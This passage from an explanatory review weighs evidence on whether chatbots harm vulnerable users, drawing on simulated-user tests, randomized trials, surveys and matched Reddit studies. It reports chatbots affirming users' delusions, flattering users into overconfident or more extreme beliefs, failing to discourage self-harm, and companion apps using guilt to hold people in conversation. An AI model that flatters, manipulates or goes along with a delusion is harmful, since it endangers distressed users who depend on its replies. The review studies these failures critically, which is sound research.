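| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 |

GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 with none of the conversation history to 1.50 with half of it and 2.12 with all of it. Grok was unsafe even without the history. It answered a first message about a malevolent being in the mirror by recommending driving an iron nail through the glass while reciting a psalm backwards. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 became safer as the history grew, apparently because it gave them more evidence that Lee was ill. A long delusional conversation therefore does not inevitably weaken a chatbot's safeguards, contrary to what some accounts of these cases imply.

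These results are based on one invented man and, for nearly every combination, one reply. When the researchers generated five more replies for two of the combinations, Claude's were consistent and Grok's were mostly consistent. A harder problem is that the safer models might never have written Anima's lines, so they were recovering from mistakes that were not their own.

*DelusionEval* has the same difficulty but uses real people's words. It took 589 stretches of conversation, averaging about 19 messages, from 18 of the harmed users whose logs Moore and colleagues studied. Other models answered each user message in turn, always with the original conversation as the history. Another language model checked the replies for 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or discouraging self-harm. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages to the history, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm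 after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

Weilnhammer and colleagues had a language model play users with five vulnerabilities, including psychosis, mania and depression. Each user had one of six aims, such as getting the chatbot to validate a belief or approve a risky plan. They ran three conversations for each combination of vulnerability and aim with each of nine chatbots, 810 in total. Concerning behaviour increased as the conversations went on, most steeply with simulated mania and psychosis. Part of that increase comes from the design, because the simulated user was told to look for a reply that would break down the chatbot's safety and could adapt after each failure. Psychologically healthy simulated users with the same six aims drew significantly less concerning replies.

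The same researchers also ran an experiment that is impossible with a real user. They replaced the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation with a calmer one, then let the same chatbot and simulated user continue from there. Over the next five turns, the chatbot's replies scored about 0.4 points lower on a ten-point scale than in the unaltered conversation. This is a true counterfactual because the same user receives two different answers. It shows that one bad reply makes later ones somewhat worse when the user is simulated, but it doesn't establish that this happens with real users.

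### Noticing distress and doing something about it

A chatbot might fail a deluded user because it doesn't detect the user's distress, or because it detects the distress but still goes along with the delusion. To distinguish these explanations, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delusion*, simulated each user twice, once with the delusion and once without. Both versions grew more distressed over 16 turns and ended by expressing thoughts of self-harm or of harming others. The researchers built 30 such characters from 40 publicly reported cases and generated 4,200 conversations with six models.

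GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed deluded users' delusions in fewer than 5% of replies, compared with 41% for Llama 3.3 70B and 53–61% for three smaller models whose weights anyone can download. In the final, dangerous phase, one of the smaller models, OLMo 3 7B, directed users without delusions to help in 37.2% of its replies, but did so in only 8.3% of its replies to deluded users. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 intervened more often when the user was deluded.

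The weaker models detected the users' distress. When the researchers asked each model to assess the user before replying, it rated the distress as moderate in at least 88% of the final turns, whether or not the user was deluded. This assessment made the replies less likely to enable harm, but mostly for users who were not deluded. The models confirmed delusions significantly less only when they first checked for a delusion and then wrote themselves advice on how to respond. But the check was often wrong. OLMo missed 80% of the delusional messages, and Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged 62% of the ordinary ones.

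*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap. The researchers sent the same 30 messages, one for each simulated day, to 15 models. The messages came from an invented man who was stressed, isolated and short of sleep, and whose suspicions about technology gradually became psychotic. Four psychology students judged when each model began to treat his experiences as a possible mental health problem. GPT-5.1 Instant did so on day 7 and GPT-5.1 Thinking on day 14, but neither ever advised him to spend less time with the chatbot. GPT-4o did so on day 22. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and two Gemini 2.5 models never treated his experiences that way.

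Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the possibility on day 3 and told him to step away from the chatbot on 28 of the 30 days. Sterna and colleagues regard this as a failure too, and call it premature medicalisation. Their study had no healthy user for comparison, so it cannot show whether Haiku detected early signs of psychosis or would have responded the same way to anyone who was tired and curious.

It is also unclear whether sending a user away is the safe choice. In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026) point out that patients tend to do worse when psychotherapy ends prematurely or the therapist imposes the ending. They think abrupt refusals by a chatbot might have similar effects. Tests that award points for disengaging are based on the assumption that it helps people, which nobody has yet checked on patients.

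### Do newer models do better?

| Study | Newest models in the study | Comparison with older ones |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues, as Dolan reports | GPT-5 | No clear difference between paid GPT-5 and GPT-4o |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 | Newer versions generally better, but not Grok |
| Nicholls and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5.2 far safer than GPT-4o; Gemini and Grok no safer than GPT-4o |
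| Sterna and colleagues | Claude 4.5 models, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude 4.5 and GPT-5.1 reacted weeks earlier than most older models; Gemini 3.1 Pro took until day 26 |
| *DelusionEval* | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20 | Large improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, but no steady trend across models |
| Aquilina and colleagues | GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 | No older version of either in the study |

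The best recent models are much safer in these tests than GPT-4o, but newer models are not always safer. Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast came out within weeks of Claude Opus 4.5 and scored far worse. A company's newer model can also do worse than its older one. In *DelusionEval*, the share of replies that endorsed delusions or showed related behaviours rose from 32.3% for GPT-4 Turbo to 50.3% for its successor GPT-4o, then fell to 15.6% for GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.7 showed about twice as much relationship-building behaviour, such as expressing romantic affection, as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 (27.0% against 13.6%).

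GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, scored 50.3% when it answered the same messages again. This is a fairer baseline for GPT-5.4's 15.6% than the 86.2% in the users' original conversations, and the improvement is still large. Using the 86.2% would exaggerate it, because the researchers chose those stretches of conversation for the original chatbot's bad behavior, so almost any second attempt would look better.

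Some of the gap between GPT-4o's two results may also come from how the studies accessed the model. Most of them used the interface for software developers (the API), which leaves out the ChatGPT app's hidden instructions and memory. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), which compared the API and the app in 56 conversations of 20 turns, notes that researchers almost never test the apps. A model may therefore behave better or worse with its users than it did in these tests.

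The evidence for a difference between the free and paid versions of ChatGPT is less clear than Dolan's headline suggests. In JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, the uncertainty ranges for the three versions' results overlapped, although GPT-5 performed better than the free product when the researchers compared them directly. If the difference is real, it matters because people at risk of psychosis are more likely to be poor and may not pay for the better version.

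### From hazard to harm

Tests with simulated users measure hazards (things that could injure a person, such as a wet floor) rather than harm (the injury itself, such as a broken hip). To estimate harm, researchers would also need to know how many vulnerable people have such conversations, how often the chatbot responds badly in ordinary use, and how a bad response affects the person reading it.

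The tests were not designed to provide any of these numbers. Weilnhammer and colleagues tried to provoke failures, and the University of Oxford, where some of them work, warns against treating the results as estimates of how often concerning exchanges occur in ordinary use. *DelusionEval* selects some of the worst moments in 18 people's conversations. A bad score in either test shows that a product can behave dangerously, but not how often it does.

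The last of the missing numbers, the effect on the reader, matters most for causation. In an invented example, 1,000 people a year tell a chatbot about a developing delusion, and a new version reduces the share who get a validating reply from 50% to 15%. If one in 50 of those who get such a reply develops an illness they would otherwise have avoided, the chatbot causes ten cases a year before the change and three after it. If the reply only shapes an illness that is already under way, the chatbot causes no cases before or after the change, yet the test scores would be the same.

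Tests with simulated users can't show what happens to real people, even when the simulated users' messages become more delusional. *AI Psychosis* (2026) tracked delusion-related language through simulated conversations and found that it grew much less when the chatbot adjusted its replies to the current level of that language. This may be worth trying as a safeguard, but the test only showed a change in the output of a program imitating a patient. Morrin and colleagues add that even a real person's messages are a poor guide to their state of mind, since some of the patients at highest risk say the least. They want researchers to measure what happens to people after a conversation, including how certain they are of their beliefs, whether they will still consider contrary evidence, and how they sleep that night.

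The Bayesian model shows that flattery could lead someone to false certainty, and the tests show that some widely used chatbots do flatter delusions. Neither shows that a chatbot harmed anyone, or how often that happens. The tests do help establish whether a better answer was available, which is one part of the counterfactual. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 could respond safely to Lee's full history in December 2025, so building such a chatbot was technically possible by then. Whether a real Lee would have listened remains unknown.

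## Experiments with human participants

Researchers can study how people react to chatbots by giving groups different chatbots, or giving one group another activity, and comparing the results. The comparison is most reliable when researchers assign people at random. For example, a computer could randomly choose 500 of 1,000 volunteers to talk to a chatbot every evening and give the other 500 word puzzles. Some volunteers may be grieving or sleeping badly, but random assignment will put roughly equal numbers of them in each group.

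Random assignment therefore removes confounding, apart from chance differences that shrink as the groups get larger. It also removes reverse causation, because an illness that is just beginning cannot influence the computer's choice. If the chatbot group ends the month worse off by more than chance would explain, the chatbot is the likely cause. But random assignment protects only the comparison between the assigned groups, not comparisons based on what the volunteers decide for themselves, such as how long to chat. The protection also weakens if many volunteers drop out.

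### A month of ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial, by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI. The analysis covers 981 people who were asked to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Each of the nine groups combined one mode (text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice) with one type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

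Neither the assigned mode nor the assigned type of conversation had a significant effect on these outcomes. People who chose to spend longer with the chatbot did worse, whichever group they were in.

The second result has attracted more attention, but the researchers did not randomly assign anyone to heavy use, so lonely participants may simply have chatted more. Adjusting for participants' loneliness at the start would help, but it would not account for someone who turned to the chatbot after a relationship ended in the second week.

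In the abstract of the paper's first version, from March 2025, the researchers wrote that voice chatbots at first seemed better than text chatbots for loneliness and dependence, though the advantage faded with heavy use, and that personal conversations slightly increased loneliness. In the later abstract, they report no significant effects of the assigned conditions. Readers who rely on the first version may therefore attribute effects to the experiment that the researchers no longer report.

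Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the trial cannot show whether using a chatbot is worse than not using one. If all nine versions had increased loneliness by the same amount, the groups would not have differed.

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) examined another outcome for the same 981 people and did find an effect of the assigned topic. Before and after the month, participants said whether they would choose to talk to an AI about personal issues, and whether they would choose to talk to a human. The share choosing AI rose from 31.6% to 43.2% in the group assigned personal topics and fell from 20.2% to 19.0% in the non-personal group. The share choosing a human fell by 10.3 percentage points in the personal group and 1.5 in the non-personal group. After adjustment for starting preferences, the odds of choosing AI were three times as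 high in the personal group. The researchers did not track whom people actually confided in.

Random groups of this size should begin the month with similar preferences, but these began at 31.6% and 20.2%, and a gap that wide would arise by chance less than once in 100 trials. The exclusions may explain it. The analysis left out more than 60% of the 2,539 people enrolled, many because they missed surveys or used the chatbot too little. If personal topics put off people who were wary of AI, those who remained in that group would have been keener on AI from the start. Adjusting for the starting preference corrects only part of that difference.

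Shi and colleagues also ran two shorter experiments, in which 944 people described an emotional experience for five minutes to either an AI or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger. People rated the AI above the stranger on empathy and enjoyment only if they had wanted to talk to an AI, even though its replies to them were no more empathetic than its replies to others. This is a problem for all the trials in this section, because people who seek out a chatbot may respond to it more strongly than volunteers who are assigned to one.

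### Companions, word games and strangers

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, did include people who used no chatbot. They assigned 183 participants to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, an app designed for companionship, or playing word games. Loneliness, social health and relationships did not differ significantly between the groups. With about 90 people in each, however, a simple comparison would reliably detect only a difference of roughly 0.4 standard deviations, so a smaller benefit or harm could easily have escaped notice. (The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary.)

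Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike also reported that it had more effect on their relationships. This is a correlation within the chatbot group, since they were not assigned to see it that way. The main measure also did not distinguish participants whose friendships improved from those whose friendships suffered.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes that the word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot four weeks after the study. 404 Media describes a 2026 trial with new college students in which texting with a random fellow student significantly reduced loneliness, but talking to a chatbot did not. Neither result suggests that the chatbots harmed participants.

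The largest of these trials varied how much the chatbot acted like a friend. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, adjusted the internal workings of an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, to produce five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, claimed to have feelings and showed interest in a relationship. The researchers randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults one version, with or without memory of earlier chats, and either emotional topics or government policy to discuss. Participants talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation.

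When asked whether they felt sad that the week's conversations were over, people who used a relationship-seeking chatbot scored about six points higher on a 100-point scale than people who used a colder version. They also expressed more interest in future AI companionship. At first they rated their chatbot 11 points more engaging, but the gap shrank to four points over the month.

None of this affected emotional health, a combined measure of depression, anxiety and wellbeing. The difference between the relationship-seeking and colder versions was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05. In the researchers' tests, making the model more relationship-seeking also made it much more sycophantic. A month of brief conversations with a warmer and more flattering chatbot therefore made very little difference to the average person's mental health.

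People who discussed emotional topics finished 0.06 standard deviations below those who debated policy. This gap is tiny and may not represent harm, because compared with people who had only one conversation, the emotional group was no worse off and the policy group was slightly better off. That comparison is weaker, though, because the researchers did not randomise people between the month-long and single-conversation studies.

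The study found one extra case of possible dependence for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version. The researchers defined possible dependence as missing the conversations more over time while enjoying them less. They sorted participants into four patterns by whether each of the two ratings rose or fell, and 23% showed this one. A small rise in sadness and a small fall in enjoyment could be enough to qualify, so the figure does not mean that one person in 23 became addicted.

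### What flattery does to belief and conduct

Experiments on sycophancy have produced larger effects, mostly on beliefs measured straight after a conversation. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined being in a dispute where most people online had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed their conduct or agreed with the critics. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot over eight turns. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

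| Experiment | Participants | Effect of sycophancy on feeling in the right | Effect on willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own lives, but a point on a seven-point scale is still a large effect for one conversation. In letters to the other person in the dispute, 75% of participants in the non-sycophantic condition apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% in the sycophantic condition. The sycophantic chatbot in the live experiment endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models did. Telling people that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less, but the reply influenced them just as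 much.

Cheng and colleagues compared a chatbot that took the user's side with one that disapproved. They had no neutral chatbot, partly because participants often took neutral replies as agreement. The experiments therefore cannot show how much of the difference came from flattery making people surer of themselves and how much from criticism making them less sure. This hardly matters to a company choosing between the two chatbots, but it matters for judging whether users would have been better off with no advice. The "dependence" in the paper's title refers to participants saying they were more likely, by about 13%, to return to the sycophantic chatbot. The researchers did not observe whether they did.

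*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, covering four political topics and four language models. According to *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, brief conversations with an agreeable chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain. Participants also came to think of themselves as more intelligent, more empathetic and generally better than average.

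By contrast, another experiment found that advice from a sycophantic AI moved people away from their initial leanings on average. According to the study's summary, quoted by Human Progress, 1,500 people made choices in 30 situations from economics and the social sciences. The AI was measurably sycophantic and offered more arguments for whatever each person already favoured. Most of the experts the researchers surveyed had not expected the result. Perhaps even a flattering adviser mentions some considerations the person had overlooked. Showing that a chatbot's replies are sycophantic is therefore not enough to establish that people become more extreme after talking to it.

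*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, by Batista and Griffiths, tested whether people get nearer the truth. Its 557 participants had to work out a hidden rule about sets of three numbers, starting from 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers were even. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess, rated their confidence and received another set from GPT-5.1. Someone who guesses "going up by two" and then sees 8-10-12 will feel encouraged, even though that set fits both the guess and the real rule. Seeing 2-8-14 would have exposed the mistake, because it fits only the real rule.

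| How the chatbot chose its examples | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| At random from sets that fit the rule | 29.5% |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| With instructions to be enthusiastic and agreeable | 11.8% |
| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% |
| With no special instructions | 5.9% |

Participants did about as badly with the default chatbot as with the one that deliberately confirmed their guesses, and both inflated their confidence to a similar extent. Participants found the rule five times as often when the examples were unrelated to what they had said. The result fits the Bayesian model of a user who takes selected evidence at face value. It also suggests that an effusive tone is not the main problem, because participants did no worse with the chatbot instructed to be agreeable than with the default one, and all the examples were true.

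Few researchers have followed people's reactions to sycophancy beyond a single sitting. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, reports five studies with 3,075 participants, including one study that lasted three weeks. The sycophantic chatbot immediately gave participants the kind of emotional support people usually get from those close to them, and it changed how participants approached their closest relationships. If that change persists outside a study, it could lead to the withdrawal that relatives describe in case reports, though the participants were a cross-section of Americans, not people in crisis.

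Together, the experiments establish that a chatbot's agreement can make ordinary people surer of a mistaken belief within minutes. That is general causation, but only for a mild and probably reversible effect. Someone who thinks the rule is "going up by two" will presumably give up that belief when told the correct rule, whereas a delusion persists despite contrary evidence.

### Why these trials cannot detect psychosis or suicide

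None of these trials used psychosis or suicide as an outcome, and the volunteers were not chosen for being at risk. It would be unethical to assign a person with early signs of psychosis to a chatbot that agrees with everything, for the same reason that researchers don't assign people to smoke. Researchers also take precautions with ordinary volunteers. In a preprint with the same title as the *Science* paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they chose relatively low-stakes conflicts to limit distress. Kirk and colleagues gave participants educational material every week and a button to end a conversation and report harm, which people used only for technical problems. These precautions are right, but they make the trials less like the situations in which people have come to harm.

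Participants in Fang and colleagues' trial also had far less exposure. They used ChatGPT for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours over the month, whereas the man in the press report that Augustin and colleagues cite spent more than 300 hours with a chatbot. If harm begins only after several sleepless nights of conversation, a trial of five-minute sessions would miss it however many people took part.

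Rarity is a separate obstacle. Suppose nobody among the 981 developed psychosis. If the true risk over the month is p, and one person's illness does not affect another's, the chance of seeing no cases among n people is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

With n = 981, the chance of seeing no cases falls to 5% when the risk, p, is about 0.3%. A higher risk would probably have produced at least one case, but any lower risk is compatible with seeing none. In general, when there are no cases among n people, the upper limit on the risk is about 3/n, which is known as the "rule of three". In a product with 100 million users, a risk of 0.3% would mean 300,000 people affected a month.

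Even that limit assumes the trial would have counted every case. Someone who became psychotic in the second week would probably have stopped doing the daily tasks, and the analysis would have excluded them.

The next table shows how the required number of participants grows as the harm becomes rarer. The last column assumes two equal groups, the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance and an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

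| Risk during the trial | Chance of at least one case among 981 people | Participants for a 95% chance of seeing one case | Participants needed to detect a doubling of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Over 99% | 300 | 4,600 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 3,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 30,000 | 470,000 |

A trial needs far more participants to show that a chatbot caused a rare harm than to observe a single case of it. If a harm affects one person in 10,000, a trial with 30,000 people would contain three cases on average, but those cases could have happened without the chatbot. Showing that the chatbot doubles the risk would take nearly half a million participants.

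Average scores can also miss rare but severe harm. If a chatbot made one user in 1,000 worse by three standard deviations and did not affect anyone else, the average would change by only 0.003 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues' result for relationship-seeking chatbots is compatible with a change more than ten times that size in either direction. It is good evidence that these chatbots don't make most people ill within a month, but almost no evidence about whether they occasionally make someone very ill.

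### Trials that would be ethical

Although researchers may not assign people to a more dangerous chatbot, they can assign them to a safer one. A company could add a safeguard for a random half of its users, such as a reply that questions a frightening belief and suggests calling someone. The other half would keep the existing product for now, so nobody would be worse off than before. If fewer people with the safeguard then came to serious harm, the old version must have contributed to more harm than the new one. Half a million participants would be a small share of a large company's users, but the researchers would also need consent and a way to learn who became ill.

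Withholding a safeguard is hard to defend once there is good reason to think it saves lives. The company can still randomise the order in which users receive it over a few weeks, and compare users who have it with those who are still waiting. An independent committee could monitor the results and end the comparison early.

Experiments could test many chatbot features. Shi and colleagues suggest that chatbots could encourage people in emotional conversations to contact others as well. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes an audit in which five of six companion apps responded to goodbyes with manipulation, such as guilt, which kept people engaged longer. An experiment could turn off these responses for a random half of users without putting anyone at extra risk.

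A second kind of trial offers heavy users help to cut down. Suppose 1,000 heavy users are offered weekly phone support and 1,000 similar users are not. The offer leads 40% of the first group to reduce their use sharply, and the group's average insomnia score falls two points below the other group's. If the offer affects sleep only by reducing chatbot use, the reduction lowered insomnia scores by an average of 2 / 0.4 = 5 points among the people who cut down because of the offer. That assumption may well be wrong, because a weekly call from a sympathetic person could improve sleep directly. To address this, the researchers could call both groups but discuss chatbot use with only one.

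This design is especially useful for people who have already had a chatbot-associated psychosis, because relapse is much more common than a first episode. If 30% of such patients relapsed within a year under ordinary care and 20% did so with help to stay off chatbots (both figures are invented), about 300 people in each group would be enough to detect the difference. Several hospitals together might be able to recruit that many. Because everyone in the trial would already have been ill, the result would not show whether chatbots can cause psychosis in a healthy person.

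Researchers can also test chatbots that they expect to help users, and monitor for harm. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a six-week trial of an app designed to improve wellbeing on American campuses. Loneliness fell over the term among students with and without the app, but faster among those who had it. These benefits do not show that a general chatbot is safe, because the app may have little in common with a general chatbot that agrees with a sleepless user.

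## Surveys and studies that follow users over time

A survey can include people whom it would be unethical to assign to a flattering chatbot in a trial, because researchers only ask about what they already do. But respondents chose how much to use the chatbot, so confounding is again a problem. A one-time survey also measures use and symptoms at the same time, so it usually can't show which came first.

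### Young adults with early signs of psychosis

Buck and Maheux (2026), in *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, surveyed 1,003 Americans aged 18 to 25 in July 2025 through a website that pays people to answer questionnaires. Participants completed a 21-item screening test covering possible early signs of psychosis and how distressing they were. Of the 952 people whose answers the researchers kept, 267 (28%) scored high enough to enter an "elevated risk" group. A far smaller share of people ever develop a psychotic illness, so most of this group probably never will.

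About 90% of the elevated-risk group had used generative AI, compared with 88% of the low-risk group. The groups differed more in how they used it.

| Among people who had used generative AI | Low risk (605) | Elevated risk (241) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use it several times a day | 9.9% | 22.0% | 2.56 |
| Start six or more conversations a day | 9.5% | 18.0% | 2.10 |
| Used it on the day of the survey | 30.5% | 42.7% | 1.70 |
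| Typically spend over 30 minutes per session | 10.4% | 13.3% | 1.32 (not significant) |
| See it as a therapist | 22.0% | 46.5% | 3.08 |
| See it as a friend | 28.9% | 50.6% | 2.52 |

People at elevated risk opened the chatbot more often but did not clearly stay longer, which does not quite match the all-night conversations in case reports. The abstract lists long sessions among the significant differences, but the results do not support that.

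The researchers also wrote 16 statements about delusion-like experiences with AI. Between 13.3% and 30.7% of the elevated-risk group agreed with each one, compared with 2.8% to 14.7% of the low-risk group. Agreement does not always indicate a delusion. The most popular statement was that AI is at its core an attempt by powerful people to control the world, which many healthy people might accept as a political opinion. Other statements are harder to interpret that way, such as "AI provides me facts about how others are working to harm me," which 17.0% of the elevated-risk group and 3.1% of the low-risk group agreed with.

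Some of this difference comes from how it was measured. The screening test covers unusual and suspicious thoughts, and the new statements cover similar thoughts involving AI, so a person who suspects everybody will score highly on both. Buck and Maheux acknowledge that such measures may overlap.

The results could mean that frequent chatbot use worsens symptoms, because a chatbot that agrees with a worried person several times a day could strengthen the worry and raise the screening score. Reverse causation would explain the results equally well, because a person who already feels watched has more reason to ask a chatbot about it. Loneliness could also produce both the symptoms and the frequent use. Buck and Maheux say they cannot separate these possibilities with their data.

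Users of generative AI averaged 13.9 points on the screening test and non-users 13.1, a difference that chance could easily explain. This is some evidence that merely using it does not greatly increase these symptoms in the average user, although the survey included only 106 non-users, and some of them may avoid AI because of distrust.

### The 14.7% of teenagers

A widely repeated figure comes from a survey of 3,466 Americans aged 13 to 17 that Sameer Hinduja and Justin Patchin published in the *Journal of Adolescence* in 2026. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026) reports that 14.7% of the adolescents said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves, and 13.0% said one had encouraged suicidal thoughts.

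The wording in the journal article's abstract is weaker: these teenagers were "exposed to self-harm and suicidal messages". That phrase covers encouragement, but it could also cover a dark story that the teenager had asked for. The difference matters because readers will take the figure to mean that one teenager in seven has encountered a chatbot urging self-harm.

Florida Atlantic University's *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily* is also unclear about which teenagers its percentages describe. It reports that 47.1% had experienced at least one of 13 kinds of harm, but attributes this figure once to chatbot users and once to all the teenagers surveyed. In *Setting Boundaries for AI Companions*, Gallagher (2026) treats it as a share of users. This seems more likely, because only 60.2% of the sample had ever used a chatbot, and 47.1% of the whole sample would be 78%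 of users. If the self-harm figure is also a share of users, it represents about 9% of all the teenagers surveyed.

Whichever wording is right, the survey measured what teenagers remember a chatbot writing, not whether anyone then came to harm. Some teenagers also give extreme answers as a joke, and if a few percent of respondents did so, they would noticeably change the reported rate of an uncommon experience.

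The survey counts two different cases in the same way. A teenager who had never considered self-harm might answer yes because a chatbot introduced the idea. Another might answer yes because she was already harming herself, raised the subject, and received a terrible reply. Her distress came before that reply, though the reply may have made it worse.

People's accounts of their chatbot use can also differ from what they type. In the same survey, 49.2% of teenage users gave emotional or mental health support as a reason for using chatbots. But *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* (2026), which analysed young people's keystrokes, found that they sought support for psychological symptoms relatively infrequently. Both findings could be accurate, because someone who sought support only once in a year could still report it in a survey. The researchers add that some young people may cope with distress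 through role-play instead of asking for help, but they did not measure what happened to users afterwards.

The reason for using a chatbot seems to matter. Nagata and colleagues describe a study in which young adults who used generative AI for emotional support had more depression and anxiety, while those who used it for learning had less. Reverse causation easily explains this, because people who are already unhappy look for comfort, while students look for explanations. But emotional conversations might also do harm that homework help does not.

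### Asking the same people again

Repeated surveys can show whether a change in chatbot use comes before or after a change in the person. Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia up to four times over 12 months. At any one time, between 26% and 30% of participants said they had used chatbots socially, for example for company or for advice on life decisions (Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*).

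People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to report more social chatbot use four months later. People whose use had increased also tended to report more isolation in the following survey.

This counts against the simplest form of reverse causation, in which loneliness leads people to use chatbots and the chatbots have no effect on them. It does not rule out a third factor that affects chatbot use before it affects loneliness. Suppose Ruth's closest friend begins to drift away in January. By May Ruth is spending her evenings with a chatbot, and by September the friend has stopped calling. Ruth's chatbot use rose before her loneliness peaked, but the weakening friendship caused both.

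The result was different for a second measure, overall social connection. People with less connection also went on to use chatbots more, but greater use did not predict a later fall in connection. If chatbots were taking the place of friends and family, connection should probably have fallen too. Chatbot use may change how alone people feel before it changes how connected they are, or the finding on isolation may be partly due to chance. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. Only 979 participants completed all four surveys, and those who dropped out may have fared differently.

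Nagata and colleagues describe another study, which followed adolescents in China. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. The study was not limited to generative AI, so it may understate the effects of modern companion apps. In both studies, distress came before heavier AI use, but only Folk and Dunn found evidence that heavier use also led to distress. Neither study measured psychosis or suicide.

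### Finding a fair comparison for Replika users

In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to approximate an experiment using public Reddit posts. They identified people who had written "my Replika" or "my Rep" in a forum about the companion app. For each person, they collected posts from the year before and the year after that person first posted in any Replika forum. They compared them with three groups who posted about general chatbots such as ChatGPT, about voice assistants such as Alexa, or about films and cute animals.

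Replika users may already have been lonelier than the others, which could bias a direct comparison. Propensity matching can reduce this bias. The researchers used everyone's posts from the first year to estimate each person's probability of belonging to the Replika group, called the propensity score. The estimate took account of how often people posted, which words they used, and how lonely, depressed or suicidal they sounded.

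The researchers then compare people with nearly equal scores. If Ruth's posts give her a score of 0.30, they compare her with people who also scored about 0.30 but never joined a Replika forum. Any two of these people may have little in common, but across many people, the two groups' measured traits should roughly balance. Yuan and colleagues divided the scores into 100 bands and dropped those with too few people, which left 1,984 Replika users in 70 bands. Matching reduced the largest difference between the groups from 0.42 to 0.23 standard deviations. They accepted differences of up to 0.25, though many researchers prefer a limit of 0.1.

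They then used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed:

effect = (Replika users after − Replika users before) − (matched users after − matched users before)

Suppose 4% of the Replika users' posts sound lonely in the first year and 5% in the second, while the matched users go from 3% to 3.5%. The Replika users' share rises by 1 percentage point and the matched users' share by 0.5, so the estimated effect is 0.5 points. The Replika users sounded lonelier from the start, but subtracting one change from the other removes any difference that stays constant. The method assumes that without Replika both groups would have changed by the same amount.

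| Sign in users' posts | Compared with general chatbot users | Compared with voice assistant users | Compared with film and animal forums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.44 |
| Depression | +1.28 | +1.83 | +1.67 |
| Suicidal thoughts | +1.39 | +0.95 | +0.61 |

The table gives the estimated effects in percentage points, and all nine are statistically significant. The comparison with general chatbot users suggests that the pattern is not just typical of people who like talking about AI.

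#### What the posts can measure

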